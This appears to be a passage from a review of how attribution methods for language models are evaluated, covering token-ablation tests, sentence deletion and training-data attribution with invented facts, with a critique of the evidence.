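*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) tests its method on language models with up to 32 billion parameters. It replaces the vectors of the highest-scoring tokens with zeros and measures how far the probability of the correct next token falls. In a second test, it replaces the vectors of all the other tokens instead and checks whether the probability stays high. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) deletes whole sentences to test attributions for Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. Its method did better than the standard approach in all 40 comparisons on two datasets,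 by 11% on average.

Those 40 comparisons combine the same two models, two datasets and two measures with five attribution methods, so they are not 40 independent confirmations. Both measures also depend on changing the input, so a fault in this kind of test could affect every comparison. And an 11% better score than another method's doesn't show how close either method is to a correct attribution.

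Researchers can obtain known answers for the related problem of finding the training documents that taught a language model a fact. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) trains models further on invented facts, so a model could have learned each fact only from the documents that contain it. Attribution methods did worse when several documents contained the same information or when some were misleading. They also lost relevant evidence by averaging scores over whole documents. Using only the highest-scoring tokens raised the share of correct documents they found by 35 to 72 percentage points.

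These results concern training documents, so they don't show how well any method scores the words of a prompt. But the same idea could work for prompts. If only one sentence in a prompt states an invented fact, a model that reliably answers questions about that fact must be using that sentence. This would give testers a known answer for large models without changing their weights. They still wouldn't know how much of the attribution each word of the sentence, or the question itself, should receive.
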